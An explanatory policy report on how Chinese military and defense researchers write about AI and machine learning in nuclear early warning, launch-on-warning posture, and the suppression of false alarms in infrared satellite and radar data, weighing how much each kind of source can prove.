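# Chinese military writing on AI in nuclear early warning and attack assessment

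## How a missile warning reaches China's leaders, and who writes about automating it

Strategic early warning (战略预警) means detecting an attack that threatens a whole country, especially a missile attack, and reporting it in time for leaders to act. China was late to develop it. For most of its nuclear history, China had a small arsenal, stored its warheads separately from its missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike, so a few minutes' notice made little difference. Since about 2009 it has built large radars, and then infrared satellites, that can give such notice. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and in the state companies that supply it have published technical work on how software could distinguish a real launch from noise, tell a warhead from a decoy, combine reports from several sensors and rank threats.

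Much of that software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Given thousands of radar echoes labelled "warhead" or "decoy", the program adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well, then applies the result to new echoes. PLA writers treat this work as part of intelligentization (智能化), their term for building AI into the forces. In their scheme, intelligentization follows mechanization, which brought engines and vehicles, and informatization, which brought sensors and networks.

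Warning matters most for what Chinese texts call early-warning counterstrike (预警反击), which means launching nuclear retaliation after sensors detect an attack and before it lands, similar to the American "launch on warning". The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, states that China could fire once it had "truly ascertained" that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles at it, and before those missiles exploded (reproduced in Cheng 2025, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*). That certainty would be hard to reach from sensor data in a few minutes.

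### From plume to decision

A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, gives an unusually clear public account of a warning chain. It divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). No comparable Chinese instruction is public, but China's main sensors are of the same two kinds, and for physical reasons anyone who uses them has to follow much the same order.

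A warning begins when a satellite detects the intense infrared radiation from a burning rocket engine. The satellite is in geosynchronous orbit, circling at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays over one region. The American instruction lists aurora and solar glare among the things that interfere with detection. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). Once the engine stops burning, the missile coasts through space, comparatively cold, and a satellite built to detect exhaust plumes can no longer track it.

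A radar then has to take over from the satellite. A large phased-array radar is a fixed antenna the size of a building that steers its beam electronically. It can detect a missile thousands of kilometers away once the missile has climbed above the horizon. A computer uses the missile's position and velocity to calculate where it was launched and where it is likely to land. The radar also provides an independent check on the satellite's warning. It detects reflected radio waves while the satellite detects heat, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The United States requires two sensors working on different physical principles to each confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China has the hardware for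 such a rule but probably does not impose it.

The reports go to a warning center, where staff or software decide which of them concern the same object and combine those into one track, identification or verdict. This is called data fusion. The next step, characterization, is to work out whether the object is a warhead, a decoy or debris, and what type of missile it came from. The American instruction uses "discrimination" for a coarser step, separating launches that threaten the country from those that do not. This step should screen out a missile test aimed at empty ocean. In China, the Strategic Support Force ran the large radars until it was dissolved in April 2024. Its space branch, now the Aerospace Force, answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the PLA. Cheng thinks the change has probably brought early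 warning under closer CMC oversight.

The center sends up an attack assessment, a judgment of whether the attack is real, who launched it, how large it is and what it will hit. Chinese engineering papers use a similar-sounding term, threat assessment (威胁评估), for the much narrower task of scoring or ranking individual targets by the harm they could do. A program could rank incoming objects perfectly without determining whether the country is under attack. The final decision belongs to China's top leadership, which alone can order nuclear use. The decision window is the time between when the leadership receives the warning and when a launch order would come too late.

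A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed attack). A lower alert threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed attacks. The American instruction treats this balance as adjustable, and Hayes quotes its acknowledgment that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The United States uses two settings. For strategic warning it wants almost no errors. For short-range missiles in a regional war it accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, and calls this "assured" warning. Someone would also have to choose the threshold for a machine-learning classifier, which involves the same tradeoff.

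### What China has now

China's warning sensors are new and still few. The U.S. Department of Defense assesses that in 2024 and early 2025 China probably added two satellites with likely infrared sensors to the series it calls Huoyan-1 ("fire eye"), which China describes as communications-technology test satellites. Cheng names three earlier ones, so the total may be five. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, gives a range of three to five. Gorgoń also cites a count of at least seven large ground-based phased-array radars at six sites, with a range that Chinese reports put at about 4,000 kilometers. The known sites run from Korla in the far west to Huanan County in the northeast. Gorgoń points out that with so few satellites, the loss of one could blind the system. Chinese analysts argue that China needs more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

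It is less clear whether China's missiles are ready to launch on such a warning. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads. China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles since 2020, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, and the Defense Department believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles meant for early-warning counterstrike. Yet Kristensen and colleagues believe that most warheads are in storage in normal times and that only about 34 are on missiles, a figure they call very uncertain. Warheads stored in tunnels cannot be launched on ten minutes' notice, which may be why assessments of the posture differ. Cheng thinks China is likely adopting early-warning counterstrike. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that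 China has the sensors, alerted forces and command structures for a rudimentary version but does not appear to have shifted to it yet.

There is very little public information about AI in the warning chain. The Defense Department describes AI as central to the PLA's main operational concept, in which software analyzes large volumes of battlefield data to speed up command. The department's account of early-warning counterstrike covers satellites, radars and silos but does not mention AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists the extent of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty. Outsiders who want to know what China might automate therefore turn to what Chinese researchers publish.

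### The authors

Most of the writing comes from a handful of schools, institutes and test units.

| Institution | What it is | What it writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academy of Military Science | The PLA's leading research institute, directly under the CMC | Strategy and doctrine, including the 2013 textbook |
| National Defense University | The school for senior officers | Strategy textbooks and commentary |
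| National University of Defense Technology | The PLA's main science and engineering university, in Changsha | Radar signal processing and target recognition |
| Air Force Early Warning Academy | The school for radar and warning officers, in Wuhan | Satellite false alarms, missile detection |
| Air Force Engineering University | A technical university for air and missile defense, in Xi'an | Threat assessment, defense planning |
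| Rocket Force University of Engineering | The technical school of the service that operates China's land-based missiles | Models of early-warning counterstrike |
| Missile test units | Units at ranges such as Korla, in Xinjiang | Design of target-recognition systems |
| State electronics firms | Above all China Electronics Technology Group, whose institutes build radars | Sensor and command-system engineering |

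An author's affiliation is a clue to what they can know, but it is easy to read too much into it. Staff at a missile range can see real flights, while a university group may have only simulations. The PLA hides many units behind five-digit numbers, which analysts have to match to the units. Richter and Tom used this method to trace one paper on missile recognition to the Korla test complex. One of China's large warning radars is also at Korla, but the shared location does not show that the paper's authors work on that radar.

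### How much each kind of text can prove

These texts are not all equally reliable, but foreign readers tend to group them together. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), for example, cites military textbooks, internal publications and articles by military-affiliated scholars together as signs that China might be moving toward launch on warning.

Official white papers are the most authoritative sources because they are the government's own statements of policy, but they give the least detail. The 2015 defense white paper said China would improve its strategic early warning, and the November 2025 paper on arms control, which Zhang quotes, says China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Beijing has never officially acknowledged an early-warning counterstrike posture. Omissions from a white paper prove little,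 though. The 2013 edition left out China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which alarmed some foreign analysts. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general at the Academy of Military Science, attributed the omission to the paper's different format, and the 2019 and 2025 papers both contain the pledge.

Teaching texts are franker, but they show what instructors want officers to think about, which may not be what the leadership has decided. According to the 2013 textbook, firing before the enemy's warheads explode would be consistent with no first use, since the enemy has already launched. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the pledge and called on every nuclear state to give it up. Although Fu spoke for the government and the textbook did not, the radars and silos China has built look more like preparation for launch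 on warning.

Cheng notes that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* omits the earlier textbook's passage on early-warning counterstrike, and infers that China wants to be ready to launch before impact without committing itself to doing so. Cheng attributes both books to the Academy of Military Science, but Richter and Tom list the National Defense University Press as the 2020 book's publisher. Each institution publishes its own textbook under that title. If Richter and Tom are right, the omission is a difference between two institutions' textbooks rather than a deletion from a later edition, which makes it much weaker evidence about policy.

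An engineering paper shows that a particular group thought a problem worth working on. It may describe a method in great detail without giving any sign that a military unit uses it. Counting papers also overstates how many people in the PLA are working on these questions independently. As evidence of a shift in posture, Cheng cites four articles from the Rocket Force University of Engineering that call early-warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defense and build indices to measure how well it would work. All four list what appears to be the same co-author, Chen Guiming, with small differences in spelling, so they look like the work of one research group. Similarly, Li Wenjie is first author of both Early Warning Academy papers on satellite false alarms that Richter and Tom cite.

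Procurement notices are short statements of what a unit or its purchasing office wants to buy, sometimes with a budget and a deadline. Because they involve planned spending, they are better evidence of intent than journal articles. However, the contract may be for a study or a training simulator, and a notice is not evidence that the product arrived or worked.

In a signed 2021 commentary in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, an expert used the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Its publication there means that the editors found the argument acceptable, not that it is policy. Cheng argues more generally that because the state restricts what people may publish on nuclear matters, a view that reaches print is probably at least tolerable to the leadership. Cheng also cites Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who doubts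 that expert debate has much influence on decisions under Xi.

A paper on missile warning by serving military engineers may still contain nothing about China's plans. *美国导弹预警系统的发展现状与趋势分析* (roughly, "The current state and trends of the US missile warning system") is by Han, Xing and colleagues (2019), who write from two numbered PLA units, one in Xi'an and one in Wuhan. It opens with general remarks that missile warning supports national strategic decisions and supplies real-time information for strategic defense and strategic counterattack. Quoted alone, these remarks could be mistaken for a Chinese requirement, but the rest of the article is about the United States. Han and colleagues count American satellites by type, describe three generations of radar, and list the faults of the older satellites, including slow scanning, false alarms and missed launches. They admire how the American network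 automatically hands a target from one sensor to the next, and they name infrared satellites combined with ground radars as its principal means of warning. China appears as a place the United States watches with radars in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The article has no section on Chinese sensors, proposes no system and does not discuss machine learning. All eleven of its references are to Chinese journal articles, several of them also surveys of foreign systems. The paper is therefore good evidence that PLA engineers study the American network and rate it the most complete in the world, but weak evidence that China intends to copy any particular part of it, including automatic handover. Such surveys are common in Chinese defense journals, and a keyword search for "missile warning" returns them alongside papers that propose a new method.

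## Why Chinese authors want faster warning: the fear of a missed attack

A country with a small nuclear force has good reason to fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. If a surprise strike destroys nine missiles in ten, a country that began with 1,000 still has 100, enough to devastate the attacker, but a country that began with 100 has only ten, and missile defenses may stop some of those. An enemy who expects that outcome has less reason to hold back, so the smaller force may fail to deter an attack.

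Decision theory puts the tradeoff in a simple form. Let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that an attack is real. Let M be the cost of missing a real attack and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which works out to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm should sound once an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack is nine times as bad, it should sound once the probability of an attack reaches 10 percent. The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only wakes the leadership or sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons, a false alarm does little harm and a low threshold makes sense. If it leads to a nuclear launch, a false alarm starts the war the system is meant to prevent. The fear of missing an attack is therefore a good argument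 for telling leaders early but a much weaker one for launching early.

For decades China avoided much of this problem by hiding its missiles in tunnels and moving some of them by road. If the enemy could not find them and enough survived, China could still retaliate after an attack it had failed to detect. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) summarizes a 2018 Tsinghua University report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI threatens this protection. In their account, AI would only have to make Chinese retaliation less credible, even if it did not enable the United States to find and destroy every mobile launcher. Decision makers would then come under more pressure to strike first, and would face a "dilemma" between attacking too early and losing the war.

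The worry predates the AI. In *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Gady (2018) interviewed Saalman about Chinese reactions to the 2010 American nuclear policy review. Some Chinese circles saw the American program for non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets quickly as a spear, and missile defense as a shield. Together they might let the United States destroy most of China's missiles without using a nuclear weapon and then intercept the rest.

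China's force is no longer so small. It has more than doubled since 2019, and Zhang notes that the U.S. Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. More warheads make a missed attack easier to survive. But part of the force has become more dependent on warning, because China has also built hundreds of silos, which anyone with satellite images can find. If warning comes too late to launch the missile inside a silo, the missile's survival depends on how strong the silo is and how many warheads the attacker is willing to use on it.

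### Saalman's 904 texts

Saalman had looked for this fear in Chinese technical writing some years earlier. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the results on April 24, 2018, as *Fear of false negatives: AI and China's nuclear posture*. A false negative is a missed attack, and a false positive is a false alarm. According to Richter and Tom, Saalman analyzed 904 technical writings in Chinese on AI and found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly looking for ways to prevent false negatives. Kania (2020), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, names Saalman's work as part of the foundation for later research on China's nuclear command.

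Richter and Tom give the total but not the search terms or databases behind it, and a count like this depends heavily on both. A search for papers on detection, for instance, will mostly return papers by people trying to improve it. The meaning of "false negative" also matters. To a radar engineer, it means an incoming missile that the radar failed to report. Saalman told Gady that the idea rests on "not being able to anticipate and respond quickly enough to an incoming attack", which also includes being surprised by a new kind of weapon. Saalman's example was the hypersonic glide vehicle, which China developed rapidly while the United States and Russia were pursuing their own. Faster software would relieve only part of this fear, which is much wider than the fear of a sensor failure.

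The comparison with the United States is also uneven. Engineers write about making a detector work, while military analysts write about what could go wrong when leaders rely on it. Some of the difference between the Chinese and American texts may therefore reflect their writers' professions. Papers by American radar engineers would be a fairer match.

Engineers' fears are also hard to infer from their papers, because a better detector can reduce either false alarms or missed launches. Suppose new software halves the number of false alarms without missing any more real launches. Operators can keep the lower false-alarm rate, or they can lower the alert threshold until false alarms return to the old rate and catch real launches that they would previously have missed. A paper on suppressing false alarms, like those from the Air Force Early Warning Academy, could therefore serve someone who mainly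 fears missing an attack.

The 904 texts show broad interest in avoiding missed detections, even after allowing for authors who publish the same idea several times. They cannot show how China's leaders weigh missed attacks against false alarms, because engineers do not set the threshold for a nuclear warning. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, makes a related point about research on China's arsenal: satellite images are good evidence that China is building silos, but interpreting Chinese publications to learn why is less objective.

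In the interview with Gady, Saalman said Chinese planners recognize that false information entering their systems could trigger a false alarm, and linked this to China's pursuit of quantum encryption. But the technical and strategic journals in Saalman's survey contained relatively little about keeping a human in the loop. That may be more telling, since it concerns what happens after a detector makes a mistake.

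### What official texts and textbooks ask for

The 2015 defense white paper promised to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. According to Richter and Tom, its stated purposes were to help the nuclear force survive and to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. The November 2025 arms control white paper, which Saalman quotes, has nearly the same list: "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". China built most of its new silos and launched its warning satellites between those two documents, so the wording is a poor guide to the pace of change. As early as 2018, Saalman told Gady that the 2015 text was out of date and that China's weapons were a better indication of its intentions.

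"Rapid response" is also vague, as Saalman pointed out in the same interview. It could mean launching before the enemy's warheads land, or equally, launching the surviving missiles quickly afterward, before a second wave arrives. Early warning helps with both. The white papers mention early warning and rapid response together without committing China to either kind of response.

Of the official and teaching texts, the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) comes closest to stating a preference for speed. (The Center for Strategic and International Studies, which hosts a translation, also attributes this edition to the university.) According to Richter and Tom, the textbook treats a rapid response capability and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force. It describes fast reaction as critical to reducing losses and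 seizing the initiative in a counterattack, and has very little on false alarms. Some of that speed is for other purposes, though. The book's idea of strategic early warning also covers cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, and Richter and Tom think the PLA wants to detect those mainly to shoot them down.

The textbook's chapter on deterrence helps explain why the possibility of missing an attack matters even if no attack ever comes. It lists three requirements for deterrence, which are strength, the determination to use it, and making the opponent aware of both. It also describes a middle level of nuclear deterrence, between threatening a disarming first strike and threatening a few cities, which requires enough weapons to do unbearable damage. An opponent that believes it can destroy those weapons before Beijing reacts will not find the threat very convincing, however many weapons China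 has.

Readers can still infer too much from a textbook. *Chinese Military Strategy*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American arms control group, recounts a conversation with the people who wrote an earlier *Science of Military Strategy*. They explained that by writing that China "can" launch on warning, they meant that doing so would not, in their view, break the pledge of no first use. They did not mean that China had the technical ability to do it or planned to. A passage about high alert in the 2020 book may likewise be an argument about what China ought to have.

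Richter and Tom cite one piece of evidence from outside the textbooks. The director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy was praised for getting rid of security measures that slowed command and control. It is a single case, but it suggests that someone in the service that operates the missiles gained credit for choosing speed over caution.

### The 90-second claim

The *New York Times* published the most recent review of this literature on November 23, 2026. Chris Buckley, the paper's chief China correspondent, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies for it. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the review's main finding, that Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses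 missiles* (Noude, 2026) says the studies came from both civilian and military researchers.

In the review's most widely repeated sentence, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could shorten its decision-making from the usual "15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less" by building AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems.

This is a forecast about American decisions, not a measurement, and it doesn't cover how long China's own leaders would have. The quoted sentence gives no basis for either number. The 15 to 30 minutes looks more like the flight time of an incoming missile than the time American leaders take to decide. The 90 seconds is unrelated to the 90 seconds in which China's satellites can reportedly detect a launch.

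A quicker American decision would leave China with less time before a missile is launched, but the missile's flight would take as long as it did before. A mobile launcher that an American satellite has just spotted would have less time to move, and a crisis could turn into an attack with less notice. Infrared satellites and radars cannot help before launch, because there is no rocket plume to see and nothing in flight. If the two researchers are right, they have given a strong reason to keep launchers moving or missiles on alert, but only an indirect reason to process sensor data faster.

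The review quotes American specialists. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, thinks Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Noude adds that the review does not show that AI is already locating China's missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing.

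The fear appeared in the literature well before this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics at leading universities. The writers' most common arguments about strategic stability were that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They also worried that American AI would cut the time China had to respond to an imminent attack.

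Most of the weapons behind that last worry were not nuclear. CSET lists an anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and decision-support and training software. An anti-ship missile threatens a fleet and has little effect on whether a silo survives. A good part of the concern about response time in those years was probably about a conventional war, perhaps over Taiwan, rather than about nuclear warning.

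CSET also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes based on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compares this with the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles. The same experts often cited China's lag as a reason to speed up research and investment, so an author seeking support for a project has some incentive to make the United States sound formidable. The 90-second figure would fit that pattern. But AI has advanced so much since 2020 that CSET's finding may not hold for the newer studies, and forecasts that looked inflated then may look reasonable now.

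The fear has some basis. CSET advised American military leaders to weigh the downsides carefully before developing a surveillance system that could track China's road-mobile launchers by itself. Chen and Zhu described the same capability from the Chinese side.

### Other ways to protect the force

A defender has remedies besides faster warning. Chen and Zhu suggested attacking the enemy's detection equipment, using generative adversarial networks (a kind of AI that can produce convincing fakes), misleading the enemy about where the missiles are, and strengthening silos to withstand a first strike. All of these would help even if the warning system missed the attack completely.

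China is pursuing several such protections. Stanciuc mentions a long-range missile test from a submarine in July 2026. A submarine that stays hidden can retaliate even if no sensor reported the strike on land. Noude describes studies of how AI might help the Rocket Force's ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past enemy defenses, which would let fewer surviving missiles do the same damage.

Faster warning is most attractive for missiles that cannot move or hide. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes how doubts about retaliation, and a fear of falling behind, can push a state both to automate more of its nuclear forces and to adopt launch on warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward* describes an influence in the other direction, in which developing early warning toward launch on warning gives China more reason to use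 AI to process the data. The two pressures could reinforce each other, because keeping silo missiles on alert requires quick attack assessment, and software expected to provide it makes keeping them on alert more attractive. But each step also raises F, the harm from a false alarm, because a mistaken assessment becomes more likely to cause a launch, so engineers who began by worrying about missed attacks would need to work just as hard to prevent false alarms.

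## Separating missile launches from false alarms in sensor data

The first chance to stop a false alarm comes at the satellite, where software has to distinguish rockets from other bright spots in infrared images. Li Wenjie, then a doctoral student at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, worked on this problem with colleagues there and in numbered PLA units. *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) studies objects in space that can set off an alarm. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) adds sources in the air, on the ground and in the satellite's own electronics, and surveys ways to suppress the false alarms.

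| Source | Examples | Why it can set off an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | The moon; sunlight reflected from spacecraft | It shines in the bands the satellite watches and crosses the view much as a missile does |
| Air | Sunlight on high, icy cloud; a fighter's exhaust | Ice crystals scatter sunlight strongly, and exhaust is hot |
| Hot ground | Forest fires, factories | It stands out against cooler surroundings |
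| Reflective ground | Snow, desert, calm sea | It can throw a glint of sunlight into the sensor |
| Noise | Random fluctuations in the detector and circuits | Brightness jumps with nothing there |
| Faults | Failed hardware, software errors | The output is unpredictable |

Li and colleagues illustrate the list with four historical false alarms. Two did not come from satellite detections, so better image processing would not have prevented them. In November 1979 a technician mistakenly ran a simulated Soviet attack on the American warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced randomly changing numbers of incoming missiles. The other two came from satellites. In September 1983 the sun and an American missile base lay in the same direction from a Soviet satellite, and sunlight glaring off high cloud triggered a report of an attack. In December 1990 an American satellite reported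 a missile that turned out to be a B-52 bomber.

The review also reports that during routine work in 2014, the American satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events, of which 403 were missiles. Recording a hot spot is different from reporting an attack, so the other events were not all false alarms like the one in 1983. But the people and software sorting the events had to rule out about nineteen of them for every missile.

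### Fires that outshine a rocket

In *Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2021) estimated how bright fires, one source of false alarms, appear to warning satellites. These satellites observe in two narrow infrared bands, near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers, where the atmosphere absorbs much of the radiation the ground emits. One pixel covers about a square kilometer, an area much larger than most fires, so the team calculated the brightness of a pixel that is part fire and part ordinary ground. They compared it with published data on the plume of a Titan IIIB, an American space rocket, at a height of 18 kilometers.

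The data on real fires came from MODIS, an American satellite instrument. In August 2018 it recorded 11,480 fires within view of a hypothetical warning satellite at 100° west, from which it could watch the American silo fields. Of these fires, 45 were brighter than the rocket plume in the shorter band and 723 were brighter in the longer band, where the brightest fire was about thirty times as bright as the plume.

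The two bands together are more useful than either alone. The plume was about three times as bright in the shorter band as in the longer one. Most fires were brighter in the longer band, where their median intensity was about six times higher. Software can therefore compare the bands and discount a spot that is brighter in the longer one. This works less well for the hottest fires, because a fire's radiation peaks at shorter wavelengths as it gets hotter, so a very hot fire can be brighter in the shorter band, as a rocket plume is. The study also tests only one rocket, at one height and from one angle. A smaller missile would be dimmer, so more fires would be as bright as it is.

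This work uses the American system's pixel sizes and takes its plume data from an American textbook, so it did not require data from a Chinese satellite.

### From raw image to alarm

The 2020 review groups the remedies into five types. Four work on an image or on what software finds in it, roughly in sequence. The fifth, fault diagnosis, runs in parallel with them.

Processing starts by reducing noise. Each pixel responds slightly differently to the same heat, so engineers calibrate the detector against something of known temperature, such as a heated reference plate, the moon or cold empty space. They repeat this in orbit because the response drifts. Filters then remove random errors. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of its neighborhood, which removes isolated outliers. It could also remove a distant missile that appears as a single bright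 pixel, a risk the review does not discuss.

Next, software estimates the background and suppresses it, ideally leaving only small bright spots. Li and colleagues note that traditional filters work well over a plain background such as sea or desert but leave residue where the scene is more varied. Much of this residue can look like a target.

The software then detects and tracks targets, in either order. In "detect before track", it applies a brightness threshold to each image, keeps the spots that pass, and links those that move plausibly from one image to the next. In "track before detect", it follows every candidate path, including faint ones, through several images, uses the changes in brightness to calculate how likely each path is to be real, and only then applies a threshold. Because this method combines evidence from several images before discarding any, it finds dimmer targets with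 fewer false alarms. However, it needs so much computing power and memory that, according to the review, it is hard to run in real time.

Fault diagnosis software compares readings from the satellite and ground station with years of records and flags components that are starting to fail. It might have caught the bad chip behind the 1980 false alarm, but not the 1979 false alarm, when the computers were working correctly but had been fed exercise data. Staff identified the 1979 error by checking the original data.

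Machine learning matters most in the fifth family, recognition of false targets. Li and colleagues propose building a library of known false targets from global records of hot spots and surface reflectivity, weather-satellite data and forecasts of spacecraft positions. Each entry would record a false target's time, location, brightness and shape. A program would reduce these features to a manageable number and train a classifier, such as a neural network, on them. When a new spot crossed the alarm threshold, the system would automatically pass its features to the classifier. If the classifier classified the spot as false, the system would prompt the operators to make their own judgment and would add the event to the library.

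The review reports no trial of this design. The design leaves the verdict to people, but the classifier can only suggest dismissing an alarm and never raises one that the threshold missed. Its dangerous mistake is therefore to label a real launch as a fire or a reflection, which should worry a country that fears missing an attack.

### Seventeen billion tests a day

A simple threshold is not enough, as some invented but plausible numbers show. Suppose a sensor has one million pixels and reads them all every five seconds. It reads each pixel 17,280 times a day, which makes about 17 billion readings to check against the threshold. If noise pushes one reading in a million over the threshold, the sensor produces about 17,000 false detections a day.

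One remedy is to require three detections in a row. If a given pixel has a one-in-a-million chance of error on each reading and the errors are independent, the chance that it errs three times in a row is one in 10^18, and the sensor would raise a false alarm about once in 160,000 years.

But a missile moving at three kilometers per second travels 15 kilometers between readings. If each pixel is a kilometer wide, the software has to accept the next detection anywhere within 15 pixels of the last one, a square of 961 pixels. If it allows that much room for both the second and the third detection, noise alone produces a false track about every two months. If the software instead uses the first two detections to predict where the third should be, and accepts it only within a block of nine pixels, the false tracks drop to one in 18 years.

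Requiring three detections in a row delays confirmation of a launch by at least ten seconds. If each reading has a 90 percent chance of catching a real plume, three in a row will all catch it only 73 percent of the time. A launch that fails the test can still pass on later readings while the engine burns, so the rule mostly delays detection rather than preventing it.

All of this assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is true of much electronic noise but not of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Suppose only one false detection in a thousand comes from such glare, and that the glare has a 90 percent chance of still being there at the next reading. Glare would then cause 17 false detections a day, and about 14 would pass the three-reading test. Software could discard spots that stay still, but a rocket that has just left the ground also barely moves, so the software would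 have to wait longer before deciding. Confirmation by radar matters because more readings from the same satellite are a poor check on an error that lasts.

### Lowering the threshold where a target should be

Radar engineers use prediction in a similar way. *Cognitive target detection method based on tracking information*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Radio Measurement (2022), starts from the problem that a conventional radar wastes information by applying the same strict threshold everywhere, even where it is already tracking a target and can predict roughly where the next echo should appear.

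The method projects the target's estimated position and speed forward to the next scan and draws a "prediction gate" around the result. The gate is larger when the prediction is less certain. Inside it, the software lowers the detection threshold, most of all at the center, where the target is most likely to be. To limit false detections, the designer fixes the chance that they keep a track alive after its target has vanished. In the simulation, the radar deletes a track after three scans without a matching detection, and the permitted chance is 10 percent. This allows about a 3.5 percent chance per scan of a false detection anywhere in the gate. If the gate held 100 cells, each could have a false-alarm rate about 350 times the one in a million that the conventional radar allows.

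With the looser threshold, the simulated chance of detecting the target in one scan rose from about 52 to about 80 percent, and the distance at which the radar could hold a track half the time grew from 134 to 200 kilometers. Individual scans sometimes produced worse results than with a uniform threshold across the gate. A target that strayed from its predicted position was subject to a higher threshold and became harder to detect, which might matter for a missile that maneuvers.

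In a related 2021 paper, Liu Hongliang, Chen Chao and Yue Kai combined several scans within such a gate before declaring a detection. An echo too weak to count in any one scan can count if it recurs in the right places. Richter and Tom cite that paper as a proposal for reducing false alarms. In the 2022 work, however, Liu and colleagues keep the rate of false tracks fixed and use the gain to detect more targets. The gate also exists only once the radar has a track that it already treats as real, so it does not help decide whether the first detection was genuine. The technique could carry over to missile warning, but the test used simulated targets flying at 100 and 300 meters per second, the speed of aircraft.

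### What a neural network adds

Unlike the fixed filters in the 2020 review, a neural network can learn combinations of brightness, shape and surroundings that its designers did not specify. Research on such networks has grown very quickly, and China dominates it. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 1,035 papers on finding targets only a few pixels wide, including 39 from 2020 and 320 from 2026. At least 70 percent of the publications come from Chinese laboratories. The most active researcher, with more than 30 papers, is Wei An of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

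An and seven colleagues at that university also wrote *Dynamic High-frequency Convolution for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, detectors mistake clutter for targets because a small target is an abrupt change in brightness over a few pixels, and so is a scrap of broken cloud or the bright corner of a building. A filter that responds to abrupt changes picks up all of them. The team therefore added a component that generates a new set of filters for each patch of the image, based on what is in the patch. It keeps the filters' values in a range centered on zero, which makes them sensitive to sharp changes and much less so to even areas. Later layers of the network can then learn how brightness varies around a target and around a cloud edge.

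The component was tested in seven existing networks on two public collections of single images. In APTNet, the detection rate on one collection stayed at 96.95 percent while false alarms fell from 3.22 to 1.63 per 100,000 pixels. In FC3Net, on the other collection, the detection rate rose from 89.23 to 91.25 percent and false alarms fell from 4.73 to 2.49.

These results are good for the benchmark but would be poor for a warning satellite. At 1.63 false pixels per 100,000, the million-pixel sensor in the example above would mark about 16 false pixels in every reading, or some 280,000 a day. The comparison is rough, since several false pixels may belong to one object and the test images do not show missile launches. The network also processes each image separately, so a real system would still need to link detections over time. The paper lists maritime surveillance, drone monitoring and traffic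 management as uses and does not mention missile warning.

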